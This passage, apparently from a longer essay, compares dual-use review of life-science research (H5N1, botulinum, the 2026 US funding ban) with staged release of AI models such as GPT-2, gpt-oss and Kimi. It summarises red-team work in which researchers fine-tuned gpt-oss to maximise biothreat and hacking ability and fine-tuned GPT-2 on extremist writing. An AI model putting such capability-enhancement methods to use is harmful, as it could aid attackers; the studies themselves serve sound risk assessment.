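For a chemical plant, using safer chemicals reduces the hazard, building far from towns reduces exposure, and protective clothing reduces vulnerability. The formula that combines these factors is meant to be notional, and its multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. The formula also divides by people's ability to cope, which might be zero if they lost control of a powerful AI system, making the risk unlimited. Taken literally, the formula would rank any existential danger above every ordinary harm, however unlikely the danger was, and could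 not rank existential dangers against each other.

Ordinary harms are also hard to rank, because they have no common unit and can change in unexpected ways. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it. Reducing one harm can also increase another. Tools that detect abusive language disproportionately misjudge writing by marginalised groups, so stricter filtering may protect people from insults but also silence some of those who are insulted most often.

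## Dual-use review of life-science research

Biologists who review papers for possible harm concentrate on the chance that someone will use a result to spread disease, so they don't usually have to rank dozens of dangers. They look for dual-use research of concern, meaning research with legitimate aims whose results people could readily misuse to cause serious harm. In 2003, seventeen years before NeurIPS required impact statements, a group of journals agreed to review papers for possible harm. Biology therefore has a much longer record than AI of how editors handle papers that alarm them.

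### How the practice began

In early 2001, Australian scientists working on a rodent contraceptive described a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't threaten people, but some readers feared the same method would work on smallpox. Later that year, someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail and killed several people.

*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) describes the response. In early 2003, 32 journal editors, most of them American, agreed to modify or reject papers if "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits". Late that year, a report from the US National Academies named seven kinds of experiment that should have a security review before they started, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread. Most of the seven reappear in US government policy from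 2012 to 2026. The government also set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises it on such work. Some advocates of these steps warned scientists that the government might impose harsher measures if they did nothing.

### How a microbiology journal reviews a manuscript

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) publishes the *Journal of Virology* and 15 other journals. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how ASM screens manuscripts for dangerous research. Software searches for worrying words and phrases, including the names of pathogens and toxins on the government's select-agent list, which restricts who may possess them. People also check each manuscript against a set of questions. In its 2022 checklist for editors, ASM asks whether the work focuses on a select agent and whether any experiment made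 a microbe more virulent.

If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief reviews the manuscript. It may then go to a committee that includes current and former members of the government's advisory board.

The software and the questions make up for each other's weaknesses. A search for dangerous agents might miss a virus that is harmless to people, such as mousepox, but a reader who has to answer a question about virulence would probably notice the Australian result. ASM also avoids the inconsistent flags and shortage of security specialists that NeurIPS had in 2021, because its software applies the same search to every manuscript and its last readers have years of experience with this danger.

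Even so, Gordon and colleagues found that ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, although it had published some with editorials. Imperiale and Casadevall, microbiologists who both served on the government's board for nine years, describe journals more generally in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018). They report that editors almost always published in full, usually after asking for more detail about laboratory safety and security, and often with an editorial about the work's scientific value. Such an editorial explains why the journal published the work, but not necessarily how to prepare for misuse.

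### How many papers raise concern

Journals have sent very few papers for extra review. The first two rows below come from Rappert. The last two come from Holtcamp's *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) and describe checks by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research.

| Who checked | What they checked | Share that raised concern | Outcome |
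|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 0.02% (3) went to extra security review | No rejections |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 0.04% (28) | No rejections for this reason |
| NIH researchers | 3,444 progress reports from 2009 | 2.9% in a first screening | No final count |
| NIH researchers | 734 project registrations from 2004–2008 | 1.6% in a first screening | On closer review, none that people could readily use to cause public harm |

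ASM sent about one manuscript in 5,300 for extra review, and Nature Publishing Group flagged about one in 2,600. At NeurIPS in 2021, reviewers marked harmful applications as a concern in about one submission in 175. The comparison is rough because NeurIPS reviewers were considering many harms less serious than an epidemic. The NIH checks also produced much higher rates than the journals, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on how broadly people define the problem.

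Rappert finds it remarkable that reviewers flagged so little, given that the US government spent billions of dollars more on biodefence after 2001, much of it on the kind of civilian research most likely to cause concern. He thinks the way reviewers identify and describe danger explains part of this, though the low numbers could also mean that dangerous papers are rare. Organisations publish little about the outcomes of their reviews, so reviewers elsewhere can't learn from them.

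Reviewers may also lack the knowledge they need. The bioethicist Michael Selgelid has warned that scientists generally have no training in security. Holtcamp gives the mousepox paper as an example, because neither its authors nor the editors had access to secret government information about the spread of smallpox. Under the official definition, research is of concern if someone can "reasonably" anticipate that others could misuse it directly. Imperiale and Casadevall, whose board wrote that definition, concluded that applying it requires a risk assessment that most scientists, reviewers and editors are not able to make.

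The figures can't show how many dangerous papers the journals missed. Security specialists could estimate that number by rereading a random sample of the manuscripts that passed.

Holtcamp reports that David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed a random sample of 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% (about 12 journals) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term. More recently, about half of the leading life-science journals had a relevant policy, compared with 22% of leading AI journals. The 7.7% and the later figure of about half aren't directly comparable, because a random sample includes many small journals that a list of leading ones leaves out.

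Journals very rarely refuse papers outright on security grounds, but it has happened. In a 2015 letter, *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, Nightingale mentions a study of 127 editors-in-chief, none of whom had ever refused a paper on security grounds alone. He contrasts this with an editor who told a 2008 meeting that her journal had rejected two papers. One concerned smallpox, and its author had refused to make the changes she wanted. Another journal then published it. The other paper modelled anthrax attacks, and Nightingale doesn't say what happened to it.

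### The disputed papers

A few cases have shaped most of the debate. In 2005, scientists published the genetic sequence of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic and then a reconstruction of the virus. The journals decided that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks.

The same year, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted a study of how terrorists could poison the US milk supply. The Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal not to publish it. The journal published it anyway, with an editorial arguing that open inquiry makes the public safer.

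The largest dispute began in 2011, when Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Each group had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, though the true rate may be lower because mild cases often go unrecorded.

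In December 2011, all 23 members of the advisory board voted to recommend that the journals remove key details and share them only with people who needed them. The board had no legal power over the journals, but the journals and the authors agreed. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government write a plan for getting the details to scientists with a legitimate use for them. Soon afterwards, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, and later extended the pause.

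After a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to consider revised manuscripts with more information about how easily the viruses spread. The board reversed its unanimous recommendation and supported publishing both papers in full. *Nature* published its paper in May, and *Science* followed later in the year.

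The board's members had concluded that the work was less dangerous than it first seemed, but one of them, the geneticist Ken Berns, told Holtcamp they had also "found out they couldn't make redaction work". No international system existed for passing the details to the right people, and no agency would take on the job. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* adds that one of the laboratories was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international, so no single government had clear authority over who could see the data. The authors and journals had already agreed to withhold the details, but they had nobody to store them, check applicants and send them out.

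A new charter in April 2012 removed the board's power to review and advise on specific experiments, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*. Imperiale and Casadevall have since called for a national body to help journals with these decisions, because editors often have to make them alone.

In 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery of a botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence. The available antidotes didn't seem to neutralise the toxin, and anyone with the sequence could have produced it by standard methods. The editors consulted the researchers and several US government agencies before publishing, and promised to keep the sequence confidential until an antidote existed.

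Later tests showed that existing antidotes did neutralise the toxin. Withholding the sequence was still reasonable on the evidence the editors had, but it kept other laboratories from checking the claim or starting work on a new antidote. The case is not evidence that withholding prevented any harm.

In 2018, scientists published a paper on their synthesis of horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, and critics feared that the work would help someone make smallpox. In *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021) list it with the 1918 and H5N1 papers as cases in which the reviewers in the end favoured publication.

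### Between open publication and classification

When the H5N1 papers arrived, US policy gave the government two clear choices, to let the authors publish or to classify the work. The policy dates from a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was gaining useful knowledge from American universities. The directive left the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and made classification the way to control the rest. A 1982 report had identified a small "gray area" where milder controls might make sense, but the administration didn't create any. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive.

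Classification was poorly suited to a finished academic paper. A 2009 executive order lets the government classify information only if it owns, produced or controls that information, and forbids it to classify basic research with no clear connection to national security. Exceptions exist for nuclear weapons and some patent applications, but not for viruses. The H5N1 teams had also worked in ordinary laboratories, where people without security clearance already knew the results.

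Export controls, one of the milder tools, can require a licence before someone gives unpublished technical data to a foreigner, even one working in the United States, but they don't restrict what Americans tell one another at home. The National Academy of Sciences explains that freedom-of-information law lets people request unclassified information that the government holds, even if the government doesn't own it, unless an exemption applies. An agency that agreed to store the missing H5N1 details for approved scientists might therefore have had to fight requests for them from everyone else.

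The remaining option was voluntary agreement. This worked for the botulinum paper, where one journal withheld one sequence. It worked less well for the bird flu research, because public-health laboratories in many countries wanted the details and would have needed managed access to them.

### Moving the review to before the experiment

Editors didn't want to be the only gatekeepers. At the 2008 meeting that Nightingale describes, they asked for review at every stage, starting with the first idea, and ASM repeated in 2023 that someone should flag risky work "well before the time of publication". By the time an editor reads a manuscript, the authors' colleagues have probably seen drafts, and the virus may already be stored in a lab.

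Earlier review also deals with laboratory accidents, which journals can't prevent because a pathogen can escape before anyone has written a paper. Imperiale and Casadevall note that public concern moved from terrorism to accidents after several safety lapses in US government laboratories.

| US policy | What it added |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Federal agencies review the research they fund or conduct on 15 pathogens and toxins, looking for seven dangerous effects |
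| 2014 | Universities and other institutions screen their own projects on the same 15 agents, starting in September 2015 |
| 2017 | Health officials review proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens before funding them |
| 2024 | Special review covers more kinds of federally funded experiments, with the closest scrutiny for extinct pathogens |
| 2026 | The government stops funding defined categories of research and sends borderline projects to an independent board |

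The 2012 policy appeared on 29 March, during the H5N1 dispute. Researchers whose projects raised concern had to write a plan for reducing the risk. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) reported that officials could classify the work or end its funding if milder measures failed. Berns welcomed the policy because researchers and funders would have to think about misuse before a study began.

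A list of 15 agents is easy to apply, but it draws attention away from everything not on it. Imperiale and Casadevall compare this to searching under a lamppost. Zika virus became a threat with almost no warning from experts, and officials seldom consider fungi, although some species could make effective weapons. Musunuri and colleagues point out that in 2021 the list still didn't include the virus that causes COVID-19. They contrast the US rules with Canada's, which require every institution that works with pathogens to assess dual-use risks, whoever funds the research.

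In 2014, after the laboratory lapses and more papers on enhanced viruses, the government also paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a microbe new properties. The pause lasted until December 2017, when new guidance on funding decisions replaced it.

The 2024 policy was a compromise, broader than the old rules but, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), narrower than a proposal from the previous year. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of government policy in this area, gave it an A minus in *The New York Times* (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it much clearer than the earlier guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump issued an executive order that halted federally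 funded work of this kind and called for a replacement policy.

### The funding ban of July 2026

*Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), released on 28 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban applies to work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread or resist treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. A project like the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus would probably be ineligible for federal funding today.

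Research that might fall into these categories can still get funding, but only after a review. Scientists must first state in writing whether their proposal might fall into one of them. If it might, they work with a committee at their institution to assess its risks and benefits and plan how to keep it from producing a prohibited result. A single national board then reads the assessment and advises the funder, normally within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists said were outside the categories. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

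This makes a risk analysis compulsory before the work begins and ties funding to it, which no AI conference can do. The policy is much weaker for journals, suggesting only that they consider stricter review for papers on borderline research. Authors must describe their precautions and the status of their institution's review if a journal asks them to identify such work. The ban does not cover purely computational research, even when scientists use AI to design new viruses, unless the research involves a foreign organisation or person of concern.

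Supporters of the ban think some experiments are too dangerous to justify under any safeguards. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the director of NIH (2026) said that this research could "significantly endanger American lives" and presented the ban as fulfilling a promise to the public. The policy also deals with the lamppost problem. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces a short list of pathogens with an assessment of what the research could lead to.

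The argument for outside control predates this administration. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, told Holtcamp in 2012 that pathogen researchers would disregard the public interest if left alone. He thought only a small fraction of projects needed oversight, but that regulation would also protect science, because a serious accident with an engineered pathogen would provoke a harsh reaction against all biomedical research.

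Critics expect the policy to stop useful work. ASM objected that the categories are broad and that shutting down research in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, wants the government to fund safer facilities and training instead. Even Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

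The 2025 halt supports the critics' worry. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that officials stopped 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. They also stopped some antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the new policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

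Whether officials can fund a study depends largely on how they read a few phrases. They must distinguish research with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome, which they can't fund, from research that "could potentially" have one, which they can. They must also decide whether the harm to society could be significant and weigh it against the possible benefit for new medicines. Experts disagree about the numbers needed for this judgment. Imperiale and Casadevall recall that by some estimates a disastrous laboratory accident was likely in the near future, while others put the probability near zero.

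The penalties may push institutions towards caution. A university can lose years of funding if it fails to recognise a dangerous project, but it faces no penalty for sending a harmless one to the national board. The board could correct this by quickly clearing projects that don't belong there. Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to explain how they would apply the rules. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until the agency's own requirements were ready.

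The ban is tied to federal funding, so it doesn't directly stop a privately funded company or a foreign laboratory that takes no American funds. Universities that receive federal grants will have to report privately funded work of this kind each year, and the government is considering laws that would go further.

### Whether review changed what scientists do

Review at publication has changed some papers. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that editors persuaded authors to modify or remove details on several occasions. The botulinum sequence was withheld from publication. The H5N1 authors also revised their manuscripts, but the final versions still contained the details that the board had first wanted to remove.

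The best evidence that publication review changed experiments is that the 39 influenza researchers paused future work within weeks of a recommendation about two finished papers. Review can influence later research, at least when it causes an international argument. But the effect was temporary, and papers on similar experiments were causing new controversy by 2014.

Imperiale and Casadevall cite surveys suggesting that scientists in training may avoid these areas of virology. They regard this as a loss, since the world needs virologists to respond to new epidemics. But an intention to avoid a field is weaker evidence than a decision to leave it. The trainees had also seen funding pauses and years of public argument, so journal review may have played only a small part.

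Nobody has counted the papers scientists chose not to submit or the projects they abandoned because they expected a difficult review. The low flag rates at journals are equally consistent with strong deterrence and with reviewers missing most of the danger. Funders' records don't show whether review deters risky work either. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, flagged two grant applications for possible misuse between 2009 and early 2014, but it rejected both on scientific merit.

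Researchers could test whether review under the 2012 policy discouraged risky experiments, because the policy covered 15 agents and left out many similar ones. If it did, the number of such experiments started should have fallen more for the listed agents than for the others after the policy took effect. Changes in biodefence funding would complicate the comparison, but it would be much better than counting rejections.

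Funders have had a clearer effect than journals. The 2014 pause and the 2025 halt stopped particular projects, whether or not the scientists and their editors agreed. This is good evidence that funders can change behaviour, but not that they prevented harm, because nobody knows what the stopped projects would have led to.

Journals have been losing whatever control they had over the publication of dual-use research. Biologists increasingly post preprints, which reach the public without journal review, as Musunuri and colleagues point out. An author who expects objections can also choose a journal that prints almost anything for a fee. Publishers are aware of the problem. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* describes a meeting it convened in September 2025, where journal editors discussed dual-use review with a preprint publisher.

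AI researchers could copy parts of this system with few resources. A conference could run the keyword searches that the NeurIPS chairs recommended in 2021 and send the few serious cases to a standing committee of security specialists, much as ASM does. The conference would also need to decide in advance who would store any withheld code and judge requests for it, a need the advisory board discovered too late in the case of bird flu.

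Control through funding would be harder to copy in AI research, because companies pay for much of the most advanced work themselves. Grant conditions would not bind them, just as the American ban does not bind private laboratories. A public funder could still ask the four researchers with the flaw-finding agent for a risk plan before they built it, and could refuse to pay for the exploit-writing part.

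## Staged release of models

A company that pays for its own research doesn't need a funder's permission to publish, but it may still choose to release a model in stages. It first publishes a weaker version, or gives only a few people access, and watches for misuse. Meanwhile, outsiders study the early version and build defences, such as software that detects its output. The company then decides whether to release a stronger version or give more people access. Because the risk analysis continues after the first release, it can draw on how people used the model as well as on predictions.

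Staged release works only if the early version resembles the later one closely enough to teach people something about it but is too weak to do much harm. The company must also be willing to stop the rollout, and nobody else must release an equivalent model in the meantime. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 tested all of these conditions.

### GPT-2 from February to November 2019

GPT-2 predicts the next word in a text, and can turn a few opening lines into a fairly coherent article. OpenAI trained four sizes of the model, but published only the smallest in February 2019. It withheld the rest because it feared that people would use them to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale.

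| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the model released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on social impacts and a template for sharing agreements |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

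OpenAI did not announce this schedule at the start. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis drawing on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, notes that the February announcement looked like a partial release, with a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI first called its approach "staged release" in May.

A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane how the worry began. During 2018, staff tried out the model and asked one another whether "deep fakes for text" were a problem. Some people said not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the end of the year, the employee used it to generate fake news about Brexit and posted samples to colleagues, who became more alarmed. In January, Google researchers described a related model and listed realistic long articles among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff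 expected Google to publish in the usual way and wanted to shape the debate first.

OpenAI staff had already co-written a 2018 report that asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication. But on this account, the decision about GPT-2 came from using the model, from the political climate and from a desire to set an example. Most of the detailed risk analysis came later, during the months of delay.

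### What the studies found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the work that OpenAI and four outside research groups did during those months.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI had each of the three larger models write 300 stories from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about a seized North Korean ship. Software removed clutter such as advertisements, but nobody selected the best stories. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

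The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest. The first increase was statistically significant but the second was not, although Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. Nineteen readers gave the largest model's stories full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million model. These best stories may matter more than the average, because a propagandist can discard the failures. In an earlier experiment with hand-picked stories, readers found the smallest model's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger models' stories about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article.

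Text from larger models was harder to detect. OpenAI's simple detector, tested on an even mix of human and machine text, was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. A stronger detector, which OpenAI released in November, was about 95% accurate for the largest. Even at that accuracy, most flagged posts would be human-written on a website where machine-written posts are rare. If a machine wrote 10,000 of a million posts and the detector classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about five in six flags would be wrong. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need accuracy of 99.9% or more.

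The detection results also showed a weakness in staging by size. Detectors trained on a large model's text worked well on text from smaller models, but detectors trained on a small model's text did worse on text from larger ones. Defenders who practised on the February release would therefore have prepared for an easier problem than the later releases posed. OpenAI partly solved this in May by publishing sample text from all four sizes, which let defenders train detectors on the output of models they could not yet run.

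To study extremist propaganda, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, one each on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing. They then had each copy complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The output mostly matched the ideology and vocabulary of the training text, although the white supremacist copy sometimes produced attacks on Christianity. The detector built for GROVER missed most of the generated text, but it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so even a few flagged posts from one group of accounts would be good grounds for suspicion.

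OpenAI's staff also monitored websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse, but no working code and little technical understanding. They thought media coverage had prompted most of the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who had the most resources for it.

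### Whether the findings affected the decision

OpenAI said that the Cornell results made it more inclined to release the largest model, because the gain in credibility was small. However, it also found that extremists could adapt the model and that the best detector was not accurate enough to use alone. In August, OpenAI had said that misuse of the third model or a partner's findings could change its plans, but it gave no threshold for either. It is therefore hard to know what result would have stopped the final release.

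The senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar systems built by others also contributed to the decision. Solaiman and colleagues make the same point in general terms, arguing that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, motivated people could reproduce the rest.

The outside researchers had limited independence. Their agreements required a progress update every four weeks and a copy of any manuscript 30 days before submission, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. A group that wants access to the next model also has some reason to soften its criticism of the current one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, so that auditors needn't fear losing it if they report unflattering findings.

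### Who followed OpenAI

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. They and the developers of similar models made different choices.

| Group | What it did in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, then a chatbot company | Promised not to release a bigger model before OpenAI did |
| GROVER's developers | Published training code and smaller models in May, and the largest model in September |
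| AI21 Labs, an Israeli company | Released only a model equal in size to those already public |
| NVIDIA, a chipmaker | Published code for training an 8.3-billion-parameter model in August, but not the model |
| Connor Leahy, a student in Germany | Announced in June that he would publish a copy of the largest GPT-2, then decided not to |
| Two students at Brown University | Published a copy of the largest GPT-2 in August |
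| Salesforce, a software company | Published a 1.6-billion-parameter model in September |

The groups that held back their models often doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous. AI21 thought that OpenAI had overemphasised the risk of fake news, but followed its lead out of respect. A Hugging Face employee said that releasing a larger model would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed. NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity, according to an OpenAI employee. GROVER's lead developer thought that keeping models from researchers was more dangerous than releasing them, but didn't want to annoy colleagues who disagreed. He sent the largest model to researchers who emailed him, after looking them up on Google.

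Leahy's case shows most clearly that an argument about the field's norms worked better than warnings about disinformation. He had spent about 200 hours on his copy of GPT-2, using free computing from Google that he valued at around $43,000, and said he would publish it unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, explained the disinformation risks to him in more detail than OpenAI had published. Leahy then took them more seriously but still leaned towards release. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, later told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that it mattered whether the field learned to respect a laboratory that wanted to be cautious. Leahy agreed at once and kept the model private. It turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's, so his restraint mattered mainly as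 an example.

The Brown students published their model two days after OpenAI released its third. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing, most of which they said was wasted, and one of them thought a patient person could do the same for under $10,000. Shevlane estimates that staging kept a model comparable to the full GPT-2 out of malicious users' reach for about four to seven months. OpenAI waited nearly nine months to release the full model, so the last part of the delay provided very little protection.

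### Why staging did not become a rule

Shevlane's main explanation is that too many people could reproduce the model and nobody had authority over all of them. In 2020, the machine-learning conference ICML accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. Over half the papers at such conferences typically come from universities, which have little power to stop a researcher from publishing. Companies can restrain their researchers more easily because they review papers internally and employ lawyers and publicity staff who worry about scandal.

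Commercial interests worked against staged release, and a company could help others make a dangerous model without releasing one itself. Google gave computing time to Leahy, the Brown students and GROVER's developers, and one of the Brown students said the company wanted papers that showed off its chips. NVIDIA published training code that made it easier for customers to build large models on its hardware.

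Staging also requires someone to identify when a model becomes dangerous, which is hard because most AI research advances in small steps. One researcher mocked OpenAI by pointing out how little GPT-2 had improved on the previous best score in a standard test. Researchers also tend to hear a claim that a model is unusually dangerous as a claim that it is unusually good, and many already thought that company labs took too much credit.

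Salesforce did a risk analysis without the delay of a staged release. It consulted staff at Partnership on AI, who supplied a list of questions for researchers to ask themselves before publishing but did not recommend release. Salesforce published the questions but told Shevlane that its answers were confidential, so outsiders could not check whether the answers supported release.

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

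Many academics suspected that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract attention and money. It had briefed journalists before most scientists could examine the model, and in 2019 it was raising capital as it moved away from non-profit status. Researchers outside the four partnerships had to wait for each public release. They argued that they could not find a model's weaknesses or build defences against it without using it.

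OpenAI could reasonably reply that knowing how a model works doesn't tell anyone how a government might use it for propaganda. But the restrictions also made the delay they were meant to protect less effective, since GROVER's developers and the Brown students both built their own models after failing to get the access they wanted.

The lack of visible misuse could mean either that staging worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, and its forum monitoring had still found no successful misuse when the GPT-3 paper appeared the following year. This makes it more likely that a full release in February 2019 would have led to little harm, at least from the less skilled users whom such monitoring can detect.

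Defenders of the decision reply that it was partly practice. The senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that if laboratories did not start changing their publication habits while it seemed "like a big joke", they would not be ready when it became important. This argument holds even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. But the public could mistake practice for a real emergency, and some researchers warned that people would stop listening if laboratories raised the alarm at every advance.

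The rehearsal had some effect on later releases. According to the OpenAI employee, Microsoft withheld a 17-billion-parameter language model in early 2020 because of concerns about generated text. OpenAI also staged the release of CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with captions. OpenAI's staff had worried about surveillance, but outsiders combined CLIP with other software to generate pictures, a use the staff had not expected to be so important. This is good evidence that a staged release can reveal uses that an earlier risk analysis underestimated.

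For GPT-3, OpenAI instead kept the model on its own computers and let people send it text over the internet. This allowed OpenAI to vet developers, monitor use and cut off those who broke the rules. Later stages of the release could then admit more users to the same model. Copying GPT-3 was also slower because training it took more than 100 times as much computing as training GPT-2.

### Why open weights are a final step

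A model's weights are its trained parameters. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further. A company that hosts a model can narrow access again if something goes wrong, but once it publishes the weights, it can't recall them. Baptista (2026) explains in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the developer also becomes less able to monitor use or update the model's safeguards.

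A developer can offer a hosted version of a model before publishing the weights, though the time between the two stages may be short. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot left a planned gap of 11 days between offering its Kimi K3 model online and publishing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that British and American government testers found the model's hacking ability well below that of the leading models. Eleven days may be enough for a test like that, but Solaiman and colleagues needed months to study how people responded to GPT-2.

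A developer that can't reverse the last stage of a release has to anticipate what people will do after it. OpenAI tried to do this before releasing the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as attackers and trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on exercises in breaking into practice systems.

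The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed-weight model that fell below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. Another open model already scored about as well as the altered one on most of the biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the "High" level. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss-120b.

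This analysis is much more demanding than a list of possible misuses, because the researchers tried to cause the problem and measured how far they got. But the study covered only two kinds of harm, and outsiders may find better ways to use the same weights years later. Comparing the model with existing open ones also misses a risk familiar from ethics review, that many small advances add up.

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and exercises. It said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*,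 adds that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% and the earlier Kimi K3 scored 33.3%.

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, and the model went from ranking above DeepSeek's to ranking below it. By that measure Moonshot met its aim. But anyone who replaced Kimi K3 with the new model would still get a far more capable hacking tool. An outsider might also restore some of the lost skill by training the model on the missing material, and a test like the one on gpt-oss would measure how easily. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, less than two weeks after the hosted release.

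### Limited first releases in 2026

In 2026, developers released several leading American models first to small groups of users because of the models' hacking ability. The government imposed some of these limits. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and took both offline within days to comply with an order from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

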